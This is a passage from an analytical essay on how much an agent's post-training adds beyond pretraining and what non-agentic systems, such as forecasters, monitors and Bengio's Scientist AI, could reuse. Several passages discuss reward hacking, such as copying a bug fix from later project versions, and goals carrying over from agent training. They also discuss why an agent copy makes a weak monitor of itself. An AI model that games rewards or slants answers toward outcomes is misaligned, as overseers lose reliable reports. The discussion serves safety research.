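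Repeated attempts can show that a pretrained model sometimes succeeds, but they don't show what training changed. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the change. They paired each base model with a "thinking" version trained to reason at length before answering. They sorted the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a steering vector, a direction in the base model's internal activity that pushes it towards that kind of reasoning. The base model then wrote the answers itself, with a steering vector applied wherever the thinking model would have chosen a different next token.

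One 32-billion-parameter base model solved 61 per cent of a standard set of maths problems alone and 82 per cent with steering, while its thinking version solved 96 per cent. Across four pairs in which the thinking model was trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed an average of about 76 per cent of the gap between the base and thinking models, although it affected only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. Steering in random directions made the models worse. When the thinking models were trained by distillation, steering closed only about 11 per cent of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their method may be worse at finding the right steering vectors for distilled models.

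The larger models did worse than average on the two harder tests, recovering only about half to three fifths of the gap. More importantly for the objection, the method needs the finished thinking model throughout, because it uses that model to determine when to push and in which direction. Someone therefore has to do the reinforcement learning before a few vectors can reproduce most of its effect.

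Reinforcement learning also leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after this training and found that between 68.5 and 96 per cent of parameters had stayed the same, apart from tiny numerical differences. Supervised fine-tuning changed nearly all of them. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained base, 86 per cent of parameters were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps, though the other 14 per cent of its 671 billion parameters is still about 94 billion. The changes occurred in almost every part of the network and didn't reduce to a few common directions.

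### Longer training

Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce abilities that the pretrained model lacks. Mingjie Liu and colleagues claimed in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes their method as more training steps, a wide variety of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model being trained, and training penalizes the model for moving too far from it. A reset replaces the frozen copy with a more recent one, so the model can keep changing.

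*What Broke & Why* planned its own prolonged run but cancelled it after its standard training left the model solving 19 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, down from 20 before training. Cancelling it was a reasonable way to save money, but the paper acknowledges that it never tried the ProRL recipe, so its result doesn't refute Liu and colleagues.

Other experiments also found gains from longer or different training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent, even when grading ignored format. *h1* (2025) trained a model on chains of grade-school problems that grew longer during training. On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, the model did much better than it had before training, even with 128 attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared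 reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate its own successes. Imitation improved faster at first and then levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving and gained its biggest lead on the hardest problems. That difference would be surprising if reinforcement learning only amplified existing successes.

The evidence in *PRISM* (2026) is easier to explain away. During reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to solve coding problems on which its pass rate had started at zero. But a measured rate of zero doesn't rule out a small chance of success. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 16 times in a row about 85 per cent of the time.

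*Where RL Breaks* (2026) takes a middle position, that prolonged training can go further than ordinary reinforcement learning but builds new strategies only out of skills the base model already has. This view fits most of the results above. It also weakens the objection somewhat, because a developer may need a lot of training to turn those skills into a working strategy.

### Agents that search and write code

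Maths problems are a poor stand-in for an agent's work, because an agent has to respond to the result of each action. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small collection of paragraphs. Some of their questions required two searches in sequence. To give the nationality of a film's director, for instance, an agent must first find out who the director is.

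With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved 81 and the starting model 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model had solved. With a single attempt, the trained agent succeeded 33.5 per cent of the time and the starting model 36.3 per cent. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, which is the reverse of the usual finding in maths.

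Six questions are too few to support this conclusion. If each were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22 per cent of the time. In a maths control, where the agent had no tools and had done no maths training, six problems also switched between solvable and unsolvable, three in each direction. A comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems is more convincing. Nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after fine-tuning, so the simpler method was not an adequate substitute. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to reweighting, in which training favours the existing strategies that more often lead to correct answers, which is close to what believers in elicitation would expect.

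*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, a knowledge agent's best result in two attempts beat the starting model's best in sixteen. But sixteen attempts may be too few to show what the starting model can do, since the pretrained models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed tens or hundreds to catch up with their trained versions.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study of agents. On all four of its benchmarks, which include coding and database queries, trained agents stayed ahead of untrained ones as the number of attempts grew. The advantage depended on how many turns the agents were allowed. With eight attempts, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's coding score from 48 to 59 per cent when it had the full allowance of turns, but lowered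 it from 34 to 29 per cent when it had a quarter of them.

Zhu and colleagues then put the trained and untrained models in identical situations and compared their next moves. In coding, the trained model made the better move in only 47 per cent of situations, but this rose to 67 per cent when the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand. After such a mistake, the trained model finished 38.5 per cent of the coding tasks and the untrained one finished 22.9 per cent. Training seems to have helped mostly by teaching the model to recover from errors and keep going.

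A calculation with made-up numbers shows why this matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose both models make a mistake on one step in ten, and any mistake they don't recover from ends the task. The untrained model recovers from half its mistakes and the trained model from nine in ten. Each step therefore has a 5 per cent chance of ending the task for the untrained model and a 1 per cent chance for the trained model. Their chances of finishing are as follows:

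| Steps in the task | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 500 | about 1 in 140 billion | 0.7% |

On the 50-step task, the untrained model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 64 attempts, so the ability would count as already present under a pass@64 test. On the 500-step task, no practical number of attempts would reveal it. Whether training seems to add an ability therefore depends partly on the length of the task, even when the models are the same, and results from short maths problems probably understate what reinforcement learning contributes to agents.

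Yue and colleagues began their maths experiments with purely pretrained models, but Zhai and colleagues began with one that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Even if reinforcement learning had added nothing to that model, the ability could have come from earlier post-training rather than from pretraining.

### Small changes that are hard to find

Even if the elicitation view is right and an agent differs from its pretrained model only by a small adjustment, finding that adjustment can still take a lot of work. Similarly, someone who doesn't know a safe's six-digit combination could need hundreds of thousands of tries to open it.

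Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty. In group relative policy optimisation, which compares several attempts at the same task, the model learns nothing from the final reward if every attempt fails. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, about 83 per cent of groups of eight contain at least one success. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent of groups do, and the developer still pays to run the rest. For an agent, each attempt may involve dozens of actions in a simulated environment.

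*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a path-finding task that the starting model never solved. The model earned no reward and didn't learn the task under any of them, even though two ran about five times as long as the others. All four methods succeeded on a version of the task that the starting model already solved about 20 per cent of the time.

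The studies that found small changes did not find a way to make them with less training. Mukherjee and colleagues had to complete a full run of reinforcement learning before they could tell which parameters mattered. They then trained only those parameters, using the same data and number of updates. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the length of the finished program but not the work needed to produce it.

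An ability that appears once in hundreds of attempts is also of little use to a customer. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to investigate a model's potential, not its practical value. Someone has to run all the attempts and recognise the good one. Automated tests can do this for some programs, but a person may have to read every draft of a legal memo. An agent that sends emails or alters a live database can't undo its failed attempts. A developer who builds a non-agentic system from the same pretrained model gets the same unreliable abilities, and has to do some further training to make them dependable.

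### What "thin" can mean

Someone who calls post-training a thin layer might mean that it changes few parameters, uses little compute, costs little money or makes little difference to performance. These are separate claims. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training left most parameters unchanged but took more than 8,000 steps on a very large model. LIMA's training used little compute yet turned a text predictor into a useful assistant.

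The compute used in training can also be a poor measure of its cost, because the developer may have to pay specialists to write examples, or engineers to build simulated environments and reliable ways to check whether the model succeeded.

The number of changed parameters hardly matters for switching to a non-agentic system, because an agent's owner can start again from a saved copy of the pretrained model rather than reverse the changes. The difference in performance matters more, since customers compare finished products, and it is often large on a single attempt. None of these experiments measured the cost of getting comparable performance from a non-agentic system.

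The evidence gives some support to the premise that most of the capability comes from pretraining. The support is good for short maths problems, where pretrained models can already find most of the solutions. For agents that must work through hundreds of steps, the evidence favours the weaker claim that pretraining supplies most of the component skills and later training makes them work together.

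## Training done only for agents, and whether it carries over

The objection's third premise is that anything developers add to a pretrained model to make it an agent is either cheap or reusable. Much of what they add is further training, mostly reinforcement learning on simulated work. This training costs far more than it did in 2024. A non-agentic project could reuse some of what the training produces, but probably not the most expensive part.

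### How a model learns to act

Reinforcement learning for an agent needs an environment, a task and a grader. The environment is the set of actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. The task is an instruction, and the grader decides whether the model carried it out. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Airbnb's website with realistic listings, prices and filters. The model gets a structured description of each page and can click or type into fields. A task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in some city on given dates, and the grader checks the answer.

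To build coding environments, the Chinese company DeepSeek collected millions of public bug reports and similar requests from GitHub, each paired with the code change that resolved it, according to its report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). An AI agent then installed the software each project needed and ran the project's tests. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed before. For other kinds of work, an agent created the environment itself. It filled a database with information from the internet, wrote tools for querying it, and then wrote tasks and programs to check the answers. One task, which is hard to solve but easy to check, asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou in which the price of the second night's hotel determines how much the traveller may spend on restaurants.

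The model then attempts each task several times. In DeepSeek's version of group relative policy optimisation, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed and success earns 1, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts score +0.75 and the failures −0.25. The program then adjusts the weights so that every choice in the successful attempts becomes a little more likely and every choice in the failures a little less likely. It doesn't need to identify which of forty commands fixed the bug, because over thousands of tasks useful commands appear more often in successes than in failures, so the combined adjustments make them more likely.

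Training tasks become less useful as the model improves. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at a task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time at first, and one said a developer might discard the task once the success rate reaches about 70 per cent. A better model therefore needs harder tasks, so some of the expense recurs.

Graders also need a lot of work, because models find ways to get the reward without doing the job. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look through later versions of the project and copy the fix. The interviewees said resistance to such tricks, known as reward hacking, was the most important mark of quality.

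### What a non-agentic project could take

This work produces several things besides the finished agent. The table lists possible uses of each for the probability tool in the earlier example.

| Product | Use for a coding agent | Possible use for the probability tool |
|---|---|---|
| Environments and tasks | Practice | A source of statements that a program can check |
| Graders | Deciding the reward | Labelling those statements true or false |
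| Training software | Running attempts and updating weights | The same, with a different reward |
| Recorded attempts | Examples to imitate | Cases to judge: did this attempt succeed? |
| Weights | The agent itself | A starting point, possibly with an agent's habits |

DeepSeek's training data for web search is close to what the probability tool needs. One agent writes a question and a reference answer, several others try to answer the question, and another checks all the answers by searching. DeepSeek keeps the item only if the reference answer is right and every other answer is wrong. Each item therefore contains a true statement and some false ones that a capable model gave as answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 50,275 search tasks, though not all of them came from this process. Anyone building the probability tool would otherwise have to pay for a collection like this.

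Barber and Denain report that companies use environments mainly for reinforcement learning, but also as benchmarks and to generate worked examples for supervised training. Prime Intellect, which rents out computing power, offers open-source libraries for building environments and running large-scale reinforcement learning.

A non-agentic project could make only limited use of environments built to train agents, because some would be unavailable to it and others irrelevant. Laboratories build many environments in-house, and some buyers evidently pay a lot to keep environments from competitors, since an exclusive contract costs four or five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Much of the growth is in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A simulated expense system can generate thousands of statements about whether someone filled in a form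 correctly, but these would be of little use to a tool for judging medical claims.

### What the training costs

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training of V3 at 2.788 million GPU hours, of which post-training took 5,000, or about 0.2 per cent. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reported a post-training budget of more than 10 per cent of the pretraining cost. It also attributed the weaknesses of open models on hard tasks partly to spending too little on post-training.

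xAI seems to have gone much further with Grok 4. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported the company's statement that it had used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) describes the spending on reinforcement learning and pretraining as equal. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million in total, so an equal split would put about $245 million into reinforcement learning. Neither number is firm. Epoch AI's total depends on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3, and the equal split comes from a second-hand account. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* describes xAI as using its 200,000-GPU cluster to refine reasoning "at pretraining scale", which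 could refer to the size of the cluster and not to the total amount of computing.

Someone who starts again from the pretrained model keeps only the computing that went into pretraining. With DeepSeek's 2024 proportions, that is 99.8 per cent of the computing that went into the finished model. If post-training takes a tenth as much computing as pretraining, the figure is 91 per cent, and if the two take the same amount, it is 50 per cent.

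Comparable figures for 2026 models are hard to find, but *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives some reason to expect the share to keep rising. It fitted a formula to experiments with small models to estimate the best split of computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 per cent for one with 680 million. Commercial models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, so the direction of the trend is more informative than the percentages.

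These shares overstate what developers spend on agents alone. DeepSeek's post-training also covers mathematics, programming puzzles, logic, writing and general questions. DeepSeek first trains a specialist for each area, starting from the same pretrained checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and then uses the specialists to produce training data for the final model. This supports the objection, because a non-agentic specialist could be trained from the same checkpoint. But DeepSeek then trains the final model on reasoning, agent work and human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning, and nobody can separate the effect of the agent training from the rest in the resulting weights.

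Environments cost less than computing, though the sums are still large. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. They compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack costs perhaps $300,000. Most individual tasks cost between $200 and $2,000.

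Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates how much computing each task then uses. Suppose that an attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, and that the developer runs 64 attempts. One training run costs

$$0.5 \times \$15 \times 64 = \$480$$

per task, and using the task in five runs brings this to $2,400. Mechanize sells environments and uses the sum to argue that laboratories should pay more for good ones, so it has an interest in a high figure. If the estimate is roughly right, though, more of the money goes into running attempts than into buying tasks. A purchased task remains available to another project. The computing leaves only recorded attempts and changed weights, which a non-agentic project may not want.

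Agents are also making environments cheaper to build. At the prices Barber and Denain report, DeepSeek's roughly 85,000 agent tasks would have cost between $17 million and $170 million. DeepSeek presumably paid much less, because its agents did most of the building. The same agents could build tests and labelled statements for a non-agentic system, so here progress in agents would directly help develop an alternative to them.

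### Agent data before post-training

Developers have begun training models on records of agents at work before post-training. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, argue that post-training otherwise has to simultaneously teach a general model how to act and how experts would act. They trained a 30-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen series on about 300 billion more tokens, still using next-token prediction.

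Every web search costs money, so recording that many real episodes would have been too expensive. Su and colleagues instead had a model write a plan and a first action for each of a huge number of invented questions, without carrying out the action. They also reused attempts discarded during earlier training. At each step of an old attempt, a model wrote alternative actions. The researchers shuffled these with the original action, added a sentence choosing the original, and then added the tool's real response. Each record ended with a statement of whether the whole attempt had succeeded.

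They then gave the original base model and the new one identical fine-tuning, using three different sets of examples. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, scores rose from 26.9 to 31.4, from 28.6 to 39.9 and from 24.5 to 38.8 per cent. The original model was given no other training to match the new one's extra 300 billion tokens, so some of the gain might have come from more training of any kind. It's also unclear how much of the data was necessary. A version trained on only 50 billion tokens in the same two stages scored 35.5 per cent with the first set of examples, above the full version's 31.4.

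NVIDIA used much less training of this kind. Its report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains that pretraining includes almost no agent interactions, so the company added 65.4 billion tokens of mid-training for the larger model. Records of agents made up 10 per cent of these tokens, and most of the rest was ordinary material from software projects, such as whole repositories and bug reports with their fixes. With identical fine-tuning afterwards, the mid-training raised the model's success at fixing real bugs from 48.4 to 61.8 per cent with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, but only from 71.3 to 71.9 per cent with OpenHands, the scaffold NVIDIA normally uses for testing.

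*daVinci-Dev* (2026) says that mid-training for code usually breaks the work into separate skills, such as finding the right file or making an edit. It argues instead for richer, "agent-native" data that keeps each action together with what the agent saw before and after it.

Whether the tools' responses are masked at this stage affects how useful the result would be to a predictor. NVIDIA masked them, so the model learned to produce the agent's actions but not to predict what came back. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which trained on attempts from five different scaffolds, used no mask, so its model also practised predicting the responses, such as which tests would fail after an edit. That is closer to the probability tool's work than to an agent's. Predicting the final line of Su and colleagues' recycled records, which says whether the attempt succeeded, is a similar task.

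A developer that keeps a copy of its model from before mid-training still has a neutral shared base and can branch from it at any time. Outsiders have only what the developer releases, and NVIDIA's report counts mid-training as part of pretraining, so a released "base model" may already have been trained on agent data. Records can also pass from one generation of models to the next even when weights do not. Su and colleagues, for example, used discarded attempts from earlier agents to train a new base. Jedlička's imprints could be passed on in the same way.

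However, a base model trained on some agent data isn't necessarily an agent. It has still learned by prediction, and 6.5 billion tokens of agent records are a small fraction of the trillions used in pretraining. It may act as an agent more readily when prompted to, which is a reason to test it but not to rule it out.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) suggests that the boundary between training stages may disappear. It compared the usual sequence of stages with a unified method that mixes mid-training data into reinforcement learning. On its puzzles, the unified method did better with small and large computing budgets, while the usual sequence was competitive with medium ones. If developers adopt the unified method, they will still have the original pretrained checkpoint, but any copy with all of the general knowledge added later will also have undergone some reinforcement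 learning.

Specialised training can also damage skills that a non-agentic system needs. NVIDIA's mid-training used shorter texts than the stage before it, and the model's score on a test of reading million-token documents fell from 79.9 to 33.5. Training on only 9 billion more tokens of long documents raised the score to 81.0. The shorter length of the texts probably caused the drop, rather than the presence of agents in them.

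### From maths to other work

If a project starts from weights that have already had reinforcement learning, that training may have made them better or worse for other purposes. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran a controlled test with a 14-billion-parameter base model. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on maths problems, rewarding correct answers, and another by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's written solutions to the same problems. The table shows average scores on three groups of four benchmarks.

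| Benchmarks | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense, factual errors | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The 51.0 is the mean of the four scores that Huan and colleagues report. It replaces their printed average of 60.0, which doesn't match those scores. Both methods helped with other reasoning, but supervised fine-tuning more than halved the scores in the last group. A survey of more than 20 published models showed a similar pattern.

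Some of that damage may be superficial. The fine-tuned copy could solve competition maths but scored 1.7 per cent on a test that asks a series of linked questions about a passage of text. It may well have given answers in a form that the grader didn't accept, which a little more training could fix. Huan and colleagues explain the difference between the copies by showing that reinforcement learning disturbs the model's internal activity less. That explanation fits the maths tasks, where their measure of disturbance was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after supervised fine-tuning. It fits less well on the last group of benchmarks, where the scores differed most but the measure was almost the same for both copies (36.9 and 38.2).

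These results favour the objection, but maths problems involve no tools or long sequences of actions, so agent training may carry over less widely. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning on coding and search alone did not improve its model on three other tests of tool use, whereas training on environments it had invented improved the model substantially on all three. If learning to search doesn't help an agent use other tools, it would be optimistic to assume that it helps a non-agentic system do something quite different. However, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that records of long searches and coding sessions can improve a model's handling of long texts in general, which is some evidence of wider benefits.

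### Learning to give honest probabilities

The probability tool needs to be calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it states match how often things turn out to be true. If a weather service announces a 70 per cent chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a single dry day doesn't show the service is wrong, because about 30 per cent of those days should be dry. In a place where it rains on 30 days in 100, a service that announced a 30 per cent chance every morning would be calibrated but useless.

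The usual reward for agents does nothing for calibration. Two coding agents that each fix 60 per cent of bugs earn the same reward, even if one claims to be 60 per cent sure of its work and the other 99 per cent. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used a reward that depends on the stated probability $p$:

$$R = -(p-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error is called the Brier score, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, together with news headlines from before each forecast, and tested it on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies, after sorting the forecasts into ten groups.

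| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified group relative policy optimisation | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Lower numbers are better in both columns. The trained models beat a much larger OpenAI model, which newer models have long since replaced, but they did not beat the market. All the training ran on a single machine with eight GPUs. The starting model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, so the forecaster built on work that DeepSeek had done for other purposes. This is probably the best example of what the objection predicts, but it doesn't show how much DeepSeek's work contributed, because Turtel and colleagues didn't train a forecaster from a plain pretrained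 model for comparison.

The standard algorithm, however, made the model very overconfident. Without safeguards, 39.3 per cent of its forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent. The algorithm divides each attempt's score by the spread of rewards in its group. This is harmless when the reward is pass or fail, but it distorts rewards for probability forecasts.

Suppose that an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and that the model makes two forecasts, 0.9 and 1.0. If the event happens, the forecast of 1.0 earns 0.01 more than the other. If it doesn't, it earns 0.19 less. The average difference is

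$$0.9 \times 0.01 - 0.1 \times 0.19 = -0.01,$$

so the honest forecast is better, as it should be. With only two attempts, though, dividing by the spread turns every difference into +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse. The forecast of 1.0 then wins nine times in ten and averages +0.8, and the model learns to claim certainty. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, extreme forecasts fell to 7.9 per cent of the total. Some answers then drifted between English and Chinese or into nonsense, and the researchers added penalties for this when they trained on more questions. Software made for agents can therefore be reusable while its default settings are wrong for the new job.

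*FutureWorld* (2026) points out that Turtel's forecaster works from a fixed prompt and does no searching. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead let a model search the web and read pages before answering, and rewarded it by Brier score. Its calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent, and it made 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8. It also beat four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254. On the usual definition, that is slightly worse than always answering 50 per cent, so beating those models is little evidence that the forecasts are useful. Afifi and colleagues have released the environment, which others could use to train either an agent that researches questions or a tool that only answers them from searches already done.

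Even a reward for honest probabilities can reinforce bad reasoning when it depends on single events. If a model gives an unlikely event a 95 per cent chance and the event happens, training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that such rewards can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises the outcome.

### Abilities and habits

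People who worry about agents want a non-agentic system to have an agent's abilities without its tendency to pursue goals. The experiments above measured only abilities. For instance, none of Huan and colleagues' twelve benchmarks would reveal that a model was slanting its answers to bring about some outcome. Wide transfer from reinforcement learning may be less desirable than it seems, because the tendency to pursue goals could transfer as widely as the abilities.

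Reward hacking is one habit that could matter, because a forecaster that has learned to look for shortcuts might search for pages that reveal the result. It would then score very well in training without learning to forecast. Turtel and colleagues used another model to remove test questions whose headlines leaked the outcome, and Afifi and colleagues filtered everything their model could read. According to Barber and Denain, models have become less prone to reward hacking over the past year, but developers still treat it as a leading concern.

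The risk of passing on an agent's habits depends on what a project reuses. A simulated website or a set of tests has no habits to pass on, though a badly made grader can create some. Records of agents may pass on habits if a model learns to imitate them, but probably less so if it learns to judge whether the agents succeeded. A finished agent's weights carry the greatest risk, but they also contain the results of the most expensive computing. A cautious developer would go back to an earlier checkpoint and pay to recreate any abilities that reinforcement learning had added. LawZero, Bengio's organisation, would be stricter, since it rules out training signals based on consequences.

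Researchers could test how much this caution helps by building the same probability tool from a pretrained checkpoint, a mid-trained one and a finished agent, with the same final training for each. Comparing the tools' Brier scores would show how much ability carries over. To look for habits, they could ask each tool about settled facts, such as whether a program passed its tests last night, and in half the cases add that a high answer will lead an engineer to release the program, which has no bearing on whether the tests passed. If this changed the answers of the tool built from the agent but not those of the tool built from the pretrained checkpoint, it would be fairly good evidence that a goal had carried over from the agent's training.

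## What different non-agentic designs can reuse

A non-agentic system's design determines how much of an agent it can reuse. LawZero's *Research* treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can affect the world), each of which is a matter of degree. To build a capable system with little agency, developers therefore have to limit its affordances, its goal-directedness or both. The table lists four ways to do this, starting with the one closest to today's agents.

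| Design | Starting weights | What limits its agency | Main work still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without tools or loop | The agent's | It can only answer | Almost none |
| Bounded services | The agent's or its base model's | Fixed tasks, budgets and stopping points | Dividing up and testing each kind of work |
| Fine-tuned predictor or harm classifier | Usually a base model's | Training to estimate, and a narrow output | Labelled data, calibration and tests |
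| Scientist AI | Random numbers | Training that never rewards effects on the world | New data processing and a full training run |

### The same model without tools

The owner of a coding agent can make it much less agentic by removing its access to a computer and the loop that lets it take repeated steps. The model then reads a bug report and the relevant files and suggests one repair, which a programmer applies and tests. This change reuses all of the agent's weights and costs almost nothing. Later improvements to those weights also carry over, so in the extension of Arthur's model described earlier, the spillover from agents is close to 1 for anything in the weights.

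Some of the agent's training is wasted, though, when the model answers only once. Zhu and colleagues found that training helped agents mostly by teaching them to recover from mistakes, which a model can't do without feedback on its first answer. Suppose an agent repairs 60 programs in 100, 35 at the first attempt and 25 more after reading the failed tests. If it can't read the test results and try again, it repairs only 35. The programmer could paste in the results and ask again, but would then be spending paid time doing the scaffold's work by hand.

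This design also does the least for people who fear agents. Any goals that training put into the weights are still there, and a model that only gives advice can still affect the world through whoever takes it. It may not need to give up every tool, though. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would let their non-agentic system use searches and database lookups, as long as explicit, audited code governs them. The same rule would let a stripped-down agent look things up without choosing its own next step.

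### Bounded services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative to a single general agent. Each service does a defined task with limited time and resources, then returns its result. Drexler argued that a wide enough range of services, including some that develop new services, could do everything people expect of a general AI without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

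An insurer, for example, might use one service to extract the figures from a claim, another to compare them with the policy and another to draft a letter. An ordinary program would pass the work between them, and a person would approve the payment. All three services could run on one foundation model with different instructions or a little fine-tuning, much as DeepSeek trains its specialists from one checkpoint.

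A service can even contain an agent, such as one that has 20 minutes to repair a single bug in an isolated copy of a program. Bounded services can therefore reuse nearly everything that goes into an agent, including its weights. But if those weights encode goals that go beyond the task, only the time limit and the isolation prevent the agent from pursuing them.

Dividing up the work is the expensive part of using services, and this cost recurs with each new kind of job. Suppose training a general agent costs 300 units and setting it up for each kind of job costs 1. Services need no further training because the base model exists, but dividing each kind of job into steps, connecting the services and testing them costs 5. The services are then cheaper for 50 kinds of job, at 250 units in total compared with 350 for the agent, but more expensive for 200 kinds, at 1,000 compared with 500.

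Once someone has used the 300 units to train the agent, however, a company with one more job to automate compares 1 unit for the agent with 5 for a new service. It will choose the agent even if it only ever has 50 kinds of job, for which services would have taken fewer units in total. Sharing a base model does not prevent this. Using agents to divide up the work and write the tests might help, because it would reduce the 5 units needed for each service.

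### Fine-tuned predictors and harm classifiers

The probability tool in the earlier examples belongs to this group, and so does a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an agent's action and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

In an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio said that companies now use two kinds of monitor as guardrails. One is a small network trained on labelled examples to recognise particular harms. It takes little compute, but a more capable agent may find a loophole in it. The other is a full-scale language model, which is capable enough but has usually been trained as an agent, so Bengio doesn't trust it to be honest. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, understood that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos itself, and asked why anyone who distrusts a model would trust it to monitor itself.

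The easiest way to get a capable monitor is to copy the agent, since the copy needs no further training. But the copy may share the agent's blind spots and any hidden goals. Suppose two monitors each miss 5 per cent of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action only 0.25 per cent of the time. If they have the same weights and miss the same actions, the figure stays at 5 per cent. So a high reuse share is partly a defect in a guardrail. A monitor fine-tuned from the base model, before any reinforcement learning, is probably more independent than a copy of the agent, and one trained separately from the start is probably more independent still.

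LawZero's near-term plans also fall into this group. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that one way to demonstrate his approach is to fine-tune an existing pretrained model with the Scientist AI's objective and data, perhaps starting from the base model rather than the version trained with reinforcement learning. (The transcript has "Bayes model", which is almost certainly a mishearing.) Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training from scratch and gives a far more capable system than LawZero could otherwise build. It loses the mathematical guarantee, but Bengio thinks the result would probably be fine, depending on how much fine-tuning one is willing to do.

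LawZero wants to show that fine-tuning makes a model more honest without making it less capable, but any loss of capability will be hard to attribute. Bengio said that most open-weight models do worse on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, and he suspects that their developers overfitted them to the benchmarks. A lower score therefore wouldn't show that the new objective had damaged the model. LawZero could control for this by fine-tuning a second copy for just as long on ordinary text and comparing the two models' scores.

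### How a Scientist AI would learn

The full Scientist AI is a more radical proposal. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model that learns to imitate people will plausibly learn human drives too, and that rewarding it for pleasing people makes this worse. So they want to change the data, the objective and the signals that training may use.

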